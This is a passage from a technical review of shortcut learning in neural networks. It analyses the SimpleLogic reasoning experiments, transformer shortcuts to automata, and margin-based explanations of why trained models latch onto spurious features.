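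$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every grouping } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho, \text{ for each shortcut feature } X_s$$

The first condition requires that $Z$ add no information about the label once the core features are known. The second requires that every shortcut feature vary in reliability across some grouping. If either condition fails, the method can discard a core feature or keep a shortcut. Grouping the examples by their own labels breaks the first condition, so forming the groups requires information from outside the inputs and labels.

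Tests on real data fit both conditions. One test was to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training set. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test setting. The new method did no better with one extra annotation per picture, such as whether the person looked young, but it reached 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. More annotations presumably gave the new method more chances to find groups in which the correlation with gender differed.

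The other test was to identify the type of land cover from satellite data, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. Ordinary training scored 58.3%. The new method scored 66.1% when it grouped the data by location and 62.5% by climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score for climate to the fact that this grouping violates the first condition, because climate itself helps predict what grows in a place.

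Their guarantees cover choosing among given features and some linear combinations of them, but not networks that construct their own features from pixels. Lin and colleagues note that this is an open problem even when the environments are known. Environment labels also cannot expose a shortcut that is equally reliable in every environment. For example, comparing hospitals would not expose the asthma rule if they all gave asthmatic patients the same extra care.

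## Statistical regularities built into logical reasoning problems

The tags on the horse pictures, the habits of the sentence writers and the colours of the handwritten digits all entered the data through people's choices. Other regularities come from the task and appear even when nobody has made a mistake. Deductive reasoning is a good place to look for them because a conclusion either follows from the premises or it doesn't, so the labels can be free of noise. A program that reasons correctly then gets every example right, and no shortcut can outscore it.

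*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020) asked whether a transformer could learn to emulate reasoning from facts and rules written in English. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, cite it among works claiming that networks can do this reliably, and dispute the claim. Their transformer scored almost perfectly on problems generated like its training problems, but much worse on the same kind of problem generated differently.

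### The SimpleLogic problems

The problems come from a class that Zhang and colleagues named SimpleLogic. Each has some facts, some if-then rules and a query, as in this small example:

- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is brave.
- Rules: If kind, then calm. If calm and brave, then wise. If wise and proud, then famous.
- Query: Is Alice wise?

The answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. A method called forward chaining always finds the answer. It starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions all hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round adds "calm" and the second adds "wise", so the answer is "true" and the problem has a reasoning depth of 2. If the query were "famous", the answer would be "false", because nothing establishes that Alice is proud.

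A SimpleLogic problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and has at most four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and the depth is at most 6. The adjectives have no meaning beyond what the rules give them, and every sentence follows a template, so a model needs neither outside knowledge nor the ability to handle varied wording.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the language model BERT has enough capacity for these problems by choosing its weights by hand. The first layer reads the text, and each later layer performs a step of forward chaining. Within a layer, the attention mechanism looks up whether each condition of a rule already holds. It produces a number between 0.8 and 1 if so, and between 0 and 0.2 if not. If $s$ is the sum of these numbers for a rule's three conditions, the layer then computes

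$$10\,\big[\max(0,\, s-2.3) - \max(0,\, s-2.4)\big]$$

When all three conditions hold, $s$ is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. When any of them fails, $s$ is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy ones that always hold. The finished network solved every problem up to depth 10. Lack of capacity therefore does not explain why a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, though the proof does not establish whether training can find such weights.

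### Rules first or labels first

Picking uniformly from all possible problems would make a poor training set. Each extra rule multiplies the number of possible problems, so more than 99.99% of them have exactly 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods.

In the rules-first method, or rule-priority, a program picks the numbers of adjectives, rules and facts at random. It then writes random rules and facts in those numbers and works out the answer by forward chaining. In the labels-first method, or label-priority, the program first randomly labels each adjective as true or false of Alice, then writes facts and rules that agree with the labels. It arranges the adjectives in layers and uses the true ones in the first layer as facts. Each adjective in a later layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer before and have the same label as the adjective. Finally,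 the program adds random rules, leaving out any that would derive a false adjective from true ones.

For each method, they generated 80,000 problems of every depth from 0 to 6. They trained BERT on one set at a time and tested it on new problems from both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
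| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

At depth 6, the accuracy of the model trained on rules-first problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3% when it was tested on labels-first problems. György and colleagues describe the decline in this experiment as a drop to chance level. That is roughly right at depth 6, but the same model still solved at least 96% of labels-first problems at depths up to 3. The model trained on labels-first problems did worst at depths 2 and 3 and then improved, so its errors can't simply be due to longer chains being harder.

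Training on a mixture of both sets did not solve the problem. At depth 6, the resulting model scored 95.6% on new problems from the mixture, but its score fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the labels-first method so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs.

They stress that both methods can generate every SimpleLogic problem, so the training data did not exclude any part of the problem space. This is true of the rules-first method, but the labels-first method, as printed in their appendix, could not generate the example about Alice, because the only rule for "wise" combines "brave", a fact from the first layer, with "calm", which would have to be in a later layer. Such gaps may contribute to the poor results of the model trained on labels-first problems, but they can't explain the fall from 95.5% to 57.3%, which occurred in the model trained on rules-first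 problems.

### Why the number of rules gives away the answer

In the rules-first set, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could therefore do much better than guessing just by counting the rules.

This happens because adding facts or rules never makes a provable statement unprovable. Whatever proof it had before still works. Suppose a program writes random rules one at a time for a fixed query and a fixed set of facts. As it adds rules, the answer can change from "false" to "true" but never back. If $P_r$ is the probability that the query is provable from the first $r$ rules, then

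$$P_{r+1} - P_r = \Pr(\text{the query first becomes provable with rule } r+1) \geq 0$$

The effect can be large. A small example has three statements, A, B and Q. A is the only fact, Q is the query, and every rule has a single condition, so there are six possible rules. Q is provable if the problem includes "if A, then Q", or both "if A, then B" and "if B, then Q".

| Number of rules | Share of rule sets from which Q is provable |
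|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 or 6 | 100% |

If a problem is equally likely to have any number of rules from 0 to 6, always answering "true" is right 58% of the time. Answering "true" only when there are three or more rules is right 85% of the time, and this requires counting the rules but not reading them.

This reasoning assumes that the program chooses rules without regard to the answer and that everything else stays fixed as rules are added, although Zhang and colleagues write that it assumes nothing about the data distribution. The labels-first method breaks the first assumption because it picks the labels before the rules. The rules-first set breaks the second because problems with more rules also tend to have more adjectives. The evidence for these two sets comes instead from measurement. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of "true"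 answers rose with the number of rules in the rules-first problems, in the labels-first problems and in problems drawn uniformly, but in a slightly different pattern in each. A model that has learned the pattern from one set will therefore misjudge some problems from another.

The regularity is inherent only in the sense that it appears in ordinary samples unless someone removes it. Anyone can construct a set of problems in which the number of rules doesn't help predict the answer.

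### Other regularities in the same problems

The number of facts also goes with the answer, for the same reason, since a fact is in effect a rule without conditions. A less obvious regularity involves what Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor:

$$\text{branching factor} = \frac{\text{number of facts} + \text{total length of the rules}}{\text{number of facts} + \text{number of rules}}$$

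The length of a rule is the number of adjectives in it, including the conclusion. The example about Alice has two facts and rules of length 2, 3 and 3, so its branching factor is 10/5, or 2. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, and in the rules-first set a higher branching factor made the answer "true" less likely. The branching factor also carried information about the answer in the other two kinds of sample.

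Features can also be combined, and a combination may predict the answer much better than its parts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could list all such features, some of which may be too complicated for a person to think of.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, generated their own rules-first problems and found that the answer correlated more strongly with the number of times the queried adjective appeared in the problem (0.431) than with the number of rules (0.277). Presumably an adjective that appears often tends to be the conclusion of several rules, any of which might prove it. The branching factor had a weak positive correlation with the answer (0.082), whereas Zhang and colleagues found a negative one, possibly because the two groups balanced their problems differently.

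Some regularities in these data come from the balancing rather than from logic. Earlier work balanced unprovable problems by how far a backward search from the query goes before it fails. Vompa and Tammet found that in most unprovable problems in a set balanced this way, forward chaining from the facts stops after a few rounds. A model could therefore guess the answer from how much can be derived from the facts. The two researchers removed this shortcut by balancing on the depth of forward chaining instead.

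### What happens when the number of rules stops helping

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the rules-first set. For every number of rules up to 80, half of the problems had the answer "true". About 90% of the original problems were in this range. The table gives accuracy at depth 6.

| Trained on | Tested on rules first | Tested on balanced rules first | Tested on labels first |
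|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rules first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The model trained on the ordinary set lost 7.2 points on the balanced problems. Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this. But some of the loss may be because the balanced problems are harder, since even the model trained on the balanced set scored 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary problems. The first model lost nearly three times as much, so it probably was relying on the number of rules or on something closely related to it.

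Training on the balanced set raised accuracy on labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. This shows that the regularity had been lowering accuracy, but the gain recovers only a little over a quarter of the 38-point drop. The rest might be due to other regularities, or to the rules-first set containing too few of the long proofs common in labels-first problems. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

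### The cost of removing several regularities

Balancing discards many problems, especially those with many rules. The rules-first set had 2,322 problems with 80 rules, and only 339 would be left after removing the surplus "true" answers, while nearly all of the problems with 38 rules would remain. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated a much larger set first, then discarded problems until each number of rules was about as common as before.

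The amount of extra data follows from the share $p$ of "true" answers among problems with a given feature. Half of the problems kept must have the rarer answer, so the program has to generate at least

$$k = \frac{1}{2\min(p,\, 1-p)}$$

times as many problems as it keeps. For problems with 80 rules, $k$ is about 7. Zhang and colleagues generated ten times the original set, 5.6 million problems, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. They estimated that balancing up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times the original set.

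The cost rises quickly when the aim is to remove several regularities together, because a combination of features predicts the answer more reliably.

| Problems to balance | Share with the answer "true" | Minimum data needed, relative to the original set |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| The same, with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

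These are minimums because each row covers only one combination of values, and others may be more lopsided.

Removing every regularity is impossible. The facts, rules and query fully determine the answer, so a detailed enough description of a problem predicts the answer perfectly. For such a description, $p$ is 0 or 1, and no amount of data can balance the two answers. The feature "forward chaining reaches the query" is also a perfect predictor, and removing it would make correct reasoning useless, so a developer can only hope to remove the misleading features.

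For those, discarding data is not the only method. Vompa and Tammet edit problems to create pairs that look almost alike but have opposite answers. To make a provable query unprovable, their program removes rules or facts until the proof fails and adds others to keep the totals similar. In the other direction, it adds one rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. Combining the edited and original problems reduced three correlations with the answer at once:

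| Feature | Original problems | Combined set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.019 |
| Appearances of the queried adjective | 0.431 | 0.078 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.021 |

So researchers can weaken several known regularities at once. But a correlation near zero rules out only a linear relationship, and Vompa and Tammet warn that a network could still exploit more complicated features or traces left by the editing.

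### Present in the data is not the same as unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues argue that learning to reason from data is difficult because the regularities are inherent and a model trained on data always tends to learn them. Their measurements support the claim that the regularities are inherent in the three kinds of sample they examined. To show that models learn the regularities, they report results only from BERT, although they say the conclusion extends naturally to other neural models.

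Forward chaining always gives the correct label, so it predicts the training labels better than the number of rules does, whereas in the coloured digits colour is the best predictor.

The general bound on how many examples a learner needs does not explain BERT's reliance on the shortcut here either, because problems that the shortcut gets wrong were common enough to appear in the sample. Averaged over the seven depths, the model trained on rules-first problems got 1.4% of new rules-first problems wrong. Any fixed rule with that error rate would give about 8,000 wrong answers on 560,000 such problems, the number that Zhang and colleagues generated by each method. The model may have memorised the right answers to exceptions in its own training set, but the data contained plenty of evidence for preferring forward chaining to such a rule.

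Zhang and colleagues' results alone don't show whether another learner would have used this evidence. A learner that searched through short logical procedures might find forward chaining quickly, though its preference for such procedures would be built in. Later work, including *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) and an experiment by György and colleagues, adds written proof steps to the training data, which gives the learner more information than the answers alone.

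### Shortcuts that can be exactly right

György and colleagues also cite *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) as having found "statistical shortcuts". But Liu and colleagues define a shortcut by how a computation is organised, and such a shortcut can give the right answer on every input.

They studied finite automata, which are simple machines that read a sequence of symbols and change state after each one. If $q_t$ is the state after step $t$ and $\sigma_t$ is the symbol read at that step, then

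$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed table of transitions. The parity automaton, for example, has states 0 and 1. It starts at 0, switches state whenever it reads a 1, and stays put when it reads a 0. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, its states are 1, 1, 0, 1.

Following the transitions one at a time takes $T$ steps for a sequence of length $T$. A recurrent neural network works this way, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the number of symbols. Liu and colleagues call a series of networks, one for each length $T$, a shortcut if every network reproduces the automaton exactly and the number of layers grows more slowly than $T$. For parity, one layer is enough, because it can count all the 1s at once and then check whether the count is odd.

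"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that transformers of moderate width have shortcuts for every finite automaton, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input length $T$. The construction treats each symbol as a function from old states to new ones. One round combines neighbouring functions in pairs, the next combines those pairs, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols.

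For a large class of automata, which mathematicians call solvable, the number of layers a transformer needs does not grow with $T$. These automata break down into counters that start again after reaching a limit and memory cells that a symbol can reset, and a transformer can imitate each part with a single layer. An automaton that tracks five objects as they change places is not solvable. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and moderate width and precision can track the objects for every sequence length, unless two classes of circuits that researchers believe to be different are the same.

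Training is not guaranteed to find these solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best model got more than 99% of the states right. But training was unreliable. Of 20 eight-layer models trained on parity, the best scored 99.7%, while the median was 84.9%.

### Where the learned versions failed

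A further experiment used parity models trained on 40-bit sequences in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. Their accuracy fell sharply when the test sequences had a different proportion of 1s or were longer than the training sequences. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in all of these tests.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the transformer was counting the 1s and had learned whether a count is odd or even only for counts common in training. Fewer than one in a million random sequences of 40 bits contain five or fewer 1s, so the model would have had little practice with such sequences. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy was lower on sequences with unusual counts.

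The models did worse on low counts than on high ones. They had to give the state after every bit, so low counts often appeared near the start of a training sequence and hardly ever near the end. Liu and colleagues think the models had learned to associate the count with the position. Shifting the position numbers at random during training greatly improved the results on low counts, which supports this explanation.

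They conclude that a partly learned computational shortcut can be a statistical shortcut. Counting 1s differs from relying on the number of rules in SimpleLogic, which is only correlated with the answer. The number of 1s determines the answer completely, so counting is a correct method that the transformer had learned for only some of the counts.

They also made the transformer work step by step by inserting the correct state after each symbol during training and biasing its attention towards recent positions. These models kept perfect accuracy when the proportion of 1s or the length changed. Supplying the states without the bias did not help with longer sequences, probably because the model could still count instead of using them. The step-by-step version is slower than the shortcut because it needs one step for each symbol.

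The comparison with the LSTM adds results that Zhang and colleagues' paper lacks, for a different learner trained on the same kind of data. Trained on random 40-bit sequences labelled with their states, the LSTM learned a rule that passed every test, so the transformer's failures on parity were avoidable. The LSTM had an advantage, because its structure processes symbols one at a time and carries a state forward, which suits automata very well.

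## Shortcuts that gradient-trained networks prefer without needing them

The simplest parity problem has two bits, and the label depends on whether they differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, added a third bit that usually matches the label and worked out mathematically what a small neural network learns. The network may rely almost entirely on the third bit, even though the first two always determine the label and the data can include many examples on which the third bit is wrong.

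### An exact rule and a simpler one that usually works

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

$$y = -x_1x_2$$

so it is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they match. The third number, $x_3$, equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, and the rest are random noise. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a program that always answers $x_3$ is right 90% of the time. The examples on which $x_3$ is right form the majority group, and the others form the minority group.

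The network has two layers. Each of its $p$ units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative result with 0, and multiplies the result by an output weight $a_j$. The network then averages the units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x)$$

The network's prediction is the sign of $f(x)$. Four units can compute XOR exactly, so the network has enough capacity. LaBonte and Muthukumar start it from small random weights and train both layers by stochastic gradient descent. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising old ones.

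They prove that, with probability close to 1, the trained network satisfies

$$\text{majority accuracy} \geq 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{minority accuracy} \leq d^{-C}$$

for a large constant $C$. As $d$ grows, the network therefore becomes right on nearly all of the majority group and wrong on nearly all of the minority group. In one version of the theorem, this happens after about as many examples as a similar network needs to learn XOR without the shortcut.

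The theorem requires $\lambda$, the minority group's share of the data, to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so it must shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. If it shrinks fast enough, the sample will contain no exceptions, and no learner could be blamed for trusting $x_3$. But the condition also allows many exceptions. If $\lambda$ is $1/(\ln d)^2$, for example, it is about 1.2% when $d$ is 10,000, and a sample of 10,000 examples will contain about 118 exceptions. One exception is enough to refute the rule "always answer $x_3$". A learner that tried every pair of numbers could find the XOR rule, although such a learner would be built for targets of that kind.

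The shortcut's average error is only $\lambda$, which also shrinks, so the failure matters only to someone who needs correct answers on the minority group.

### How the shortcut gets ahead

Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone predicts the label, because the label depends on how they combine. The third number is useful immediately, since its correlation with the label is $1-2\lambda$. Training goes through three phases. The table gives their lengths up to constant factors, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta$ is the size of the starting weights.

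| Phase | Number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{(\log d)/d}\;/\eta$ | In every unit, the weight on $x_3$ comes to have the same sign as the output weight |
| Ib | $(\log\log d)/\eta$ | The weights on $x_3$ grow exponentially and dominate all the others |
| II | $\left(\frac{\log d}{\log\log d} + \log\frac{1}{\theta}\right)/\eta$ | The weights on $x_3$ grow more slowly, and the XOR weights barely grow |

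The very short first phase matters because a unit helps only if it responds to values of $x_3$ with the same sign as its output weight. Once the signs agree, enlarging either the unit's weight on $x_3$ or its output weight increases the benefit of enlarging the other.

Let $w_{sp}$ be the size of a unit's weight on $x_3$ and $w_{sig}$ the size of its weights in the direction useful for XOR. Leaving out constant factors, their growth per step in phase Ib is

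$$\Delta w_{sp} \approx \eta\,(w_{sp} + \theta), \qquad \Delta w_{sig} \lesssim \eta\left(w_{sig} + \frac{\theta\,(\log d)^C}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The XOR weights and the shortcut weights both grow faster as they get larger, but the shortcut weights receive much larger updates early on, and this advantage increases with $d$. By the end of this phase, the network outputs $x_3$ on nearly all inputs.

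In phase II, the loss function makes this harder to reverse. The *margin* of an example is its label times the network's output, $yf(x)$, so it is positive when the answer is right and larger when the network is more confident. The logistic loss gives an example with margin $\gamma$ an influence on training proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma}}$$

An example with a margin of 5 has less than 1% of the maximum influence. The majority examples are also consistent with XOR, so they could have helped the network learn it, but their margins are now so large that they hardly affect the weights. Each minority example still has a strong influence, but there are too few of them. If they are rare enough, the weights on $x_3$ even keep growing.

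### When exceptions stay common

LaBonte and Muthukumar need the minority group to shrink only for their analysis of phase II. If its share stays constant, the network still learns the shortcut first, but the minority examples eventually stop the weights on $x_3$ from growing. In an idealised model of a single unit, the shortcut's contribution to the margin settles at

$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

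which is the log-odds that the shortcut is right. The XOR weights then grow exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$ until they overtake the shortcut. If they start at 0.001, the formula gives these times:

| Minority share | Growth rate of the XOR weights | Steps until they overtake, times the step size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

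In this model, rarer exceptions slow the learning of the correct rule but do not prevent it. The evidence for whole networks comes from simulations with 100 inputs. When $\lambda$ was large enough, several units began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other units kept using the shortcut, so the network had separate parts for the two rules, which may explain why retraining only a network's last layer can help. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary and do not prove the result for the whole network. If the result holds, a network that fails when exceptions are fairly common may have stopped training too early.

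### Why maximising the margin can favour a shortcut

More training did not help in the linear problem that Puli and colleagues studied. Each of their 1,000 training examples had 300 numbers. One was the core feature, which always equalled the label. Another was the shortcut, which matched the label 90% of the time. They multiplied the shortcut by 10, and the other 298 numbers were noise.

Logistic regression classified every training example correctly, and its loss fell to about $10^{-9}$. But on new data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training set. It had relied on the shortcut for most examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

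Puli and colleagues explain this with a 2018 result by Soudry and others. When a linear rule can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

Memorising can require a smaller sum of squared weights than using the core feature, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 20,000 training examples, 100 of them exceptions, and each has 10,000 noise values. A rule that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its sum of squared weights is 1.

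The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, because its values are ten times as large. This gives the majority examples a margin of 1 and the exceptions a margin of −1. To correct the exceptions, the rule must add 2 to each of their margins. It can do so with the noise weights

$$w_{noise} = c\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{exceptions}} y_i\delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the noise in example $i$. These weights add about $10{,}000c$ to the margin of each exception, so $c$ has to be 0.0002. The sum of their squares is about $c^2 \times 100 \times 10{,}000$, or 0.04. Together with 0.01 for the shortcut, the total is 0.05. Chance overlaps between the noise in different examples raise this figure, but it stays below 1.

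Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin rule gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the sample, the number of noise values is large relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut's values are large enough. On new exceptions, the rule then does no better than guessing, because the memorised noise does not recur. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are training examples.

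The shortcut's advantage in this failure is its larger scale. A preference for simple rules can't explain the failure, because the core feature and the shortcut are equally simple. In a table of numbers, a developer could remove the advantage by rescaling every column to the same spread, but in a photograph no single column represents the background.

The XOR network fails for a different reason. It receives new examples at every step, so it has nothing to memorise, and it gets the exceptions wrong even during training.

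### What equal margins change

A rule that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, while one that relies on the shortcut tends to give the majority group larger margins. Puli and colleagues therefore tried to make the margins more equal. They prove that in their linear problem, if there are fewer inputs than training examples, only the rule that uses the core feature alone gives every training example the same positive margin. Equal margins require one equation per example, so there are more equations than weights, and no rule that puts weight on the shortcut or the noise can satisfy them all.

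They tested several loss functions that discourage large margins. One, from earlier work by other researchers, adds a penalty on the square of the model's output:

$$\log\left(1+e^{-yf(x)}\right) + \beta f(x)^2$$

They tried it on photographs of celebrities, where gender is a shortcut for recognising blond hair; on Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for telling waterbirds from landbirds; and on online comments, where mentions of certain demographic groups are a shortcut for recognising toxic comments. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut.

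| Training loss | Group labels used for tuning | Hair colour | Waterbirds | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| With output penalty | Yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| With output penalty | No | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether the learner or the task is at fault. Both methods used the same data and neither received any information about the shortcut, but the penalty raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points, so the learner was responsible for at least part of the failure. However, these are averages of only two runs, and the two ordinary runs on hair colour with group labels differed widely.

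"Ordinary training" also covers a range of learners. On the hair-colour data, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues think high values of both worked better because they kept margins from growing too large.

The preference for equal margins is justified when the core feature determines the label. When core features are noisy, the most accurate rule may use the shortcut, and the preference is no longer justified in this way.

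### Predictivity and availability

Multiplying the shortcut by 10 made it easier to use but no more accurate. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's *availability*, which is how easily a learner can extract it from the input, from its *predictivity*, which is the probability that the feature alone indicates the right label.

In the researchers' artificial data, a core feature and a shortcut feature each have their own random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The input is the sum of the two, and the researchers make a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and measured shortcut bias, which is how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the best possible classifier does, on a scale from −1 to 1.

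When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. One such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

The network's design also affected the bias. When a shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, deeper networks had a stronger bias toward it. In another comparison, Hermann and colleagues kept the data and starting weights the same and changed only the hidden units' activation function. Networks with linear units were relatively unbiased, while common nonlinear units increased the bias. This comparison is good evidence that the learner is at fault.

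They also analysed very wide two-layer networks. With linear units, the network is equally sensitive to both features, however available they are. With ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

$$(\alpha_s\mu_s)^2 - (\alpha_c\mu_c)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is a feature's availability, and $\mu$ increases with its predictivity. The subscripts $s$ and $c$ stand for shortcut and core. $\mu$ is about 1.04 for a feature that is 85% predictive and 1.28 for one that is 90% predictive. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available as the other.

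The formula gives only the direction of the bias, and its derivation uses several approximations. A result about one simplified kind of network is not enough to support Hermann and colleagues' claim that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures.

Differences in the data explain why linear models were relatively unbiased here when logistic regression failed badly for Puli and colleagues. These inputs contain only the two features, so a linear model has no noise it can use to memorise exceptions. Neither feature determines the label, so the two classes also overlap, and the model cannot keep widening its margins by scaling up its weights. If one feature is 64 times as large, the model can compensate with a weight 64 times smaller. In both studies, then, a linear model's reliance on a shortcut depends on the data as well as the training method.

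Availability also affects image classifiers. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. It relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds in animal photos, where the background usually takes up more room than the animal.

On photographs from Waterbirds, the bird feature was 99% predictive. As the researchers made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than the best classifier's. Enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background improved the results. The comparison with the best classifier may be a little unfair, because that classifier is presumably given the correct features, while the network has to find them in the pixels of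 a limited number of pictures.

### Training that undoes an exact rule

Maximising the margin causes another problem for a learner that must be right on every input. Suppose a logistic regression model starts with the exact rule $h_{\geq}$ for comparing two 3-bit numbers, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 on LEFT and −4, −2 and −1 on RIGHT, and a threshold of 0.

Now suppose someone trains it on only two examples, both correctly labelled: 7 compared with 0, and 0 compared with 7. The model already gets both right, but the logistic loss never quite reaches 0, so gradient descent keeps widening the margins. It increases all three LEFT weights by the same amount, $t$, and reduces all three RIGHT weights by $t$. When LEFT is 3 (011) and RIGHT is 4 (100), the weighted sum becomes

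$$(2+t) + (1+t) - (4+t) = t - 1$$

Once $t$ reaches 1, the model classifies 3 as at least as large as 4. With a step size of 1 and the losses of the two examples added together, this takes about 7,000 steps. In the long run, the six weights become nearly equal in size, and the model compares how many 1s each number has.

György and colleagues report a similar effect in a transformer, citing a 2023 presentation by Van den Broeck. The transformer began with weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, but training it on instances of that problem could destroy the solution. They argue that a loss that counts only wrong answers would not have done this. The hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1, might also have avoided it. But the first loss is very hard to minimise, and the hinge loss is poorly suited to predicting the next token among many possibilities.

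Gradient descent can also be very slow to reach an exact rule, even when that rule is the maximum-margin one. György and colleagues trained linear classifiers to compare numbers, using a small set of examples chosen so that the maximum-margin rule was correct on every input. They simulated gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so a badly chosen step size could not explain the delay. Training took so long that they had to plot the times on an exponential scale.

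Two things probably contribute to this. An example's influence shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so training slows as the model improves. The exact rule also needs very precise weights. In the simplest version for 50-bit numbers, the highest bit has $2^{49}$ times the weight of the lowest, so a tiny relative error can reverse the answer for two numbers close together. György and colleagues suggest that more aggressive step sizes may help, but say it is unclear whether they would work for large language models.

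The maximum-margin rule may also need a very large sample when examples are chosen at random. György and colleagues drew examples only from the inputs nearest the boundary, which should be especially informative, but the number needed to make the rule exact still grew exponentially with the number of bits. They also prove that for every linear target on $d$ bits, some set of at most $2d+2$ examples is enough for the maximum-margin classifier to learn the target exactly. For two 50-bit numbers ($d = 100$), that is at most 202 examples.

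They present the exponential growth as a case of the learner's bias interfering with exact learning. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test another learner on the same samples, so it can't show how much of the growth is specific to the maximum margin. The loss of a correct rule during training is clearer evidence against the learner, because a learner that had not changed its weights would have kept that rule.

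### Where the preference for simple rules comes from

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme preference for simple features. In its experiments, several features each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks' AUC to about 0.5, no better than chance, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.00. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. The training data contained no evidence against the simplest feature, so these results show which rule the networks preferred, but not that they would ignore such evidence.

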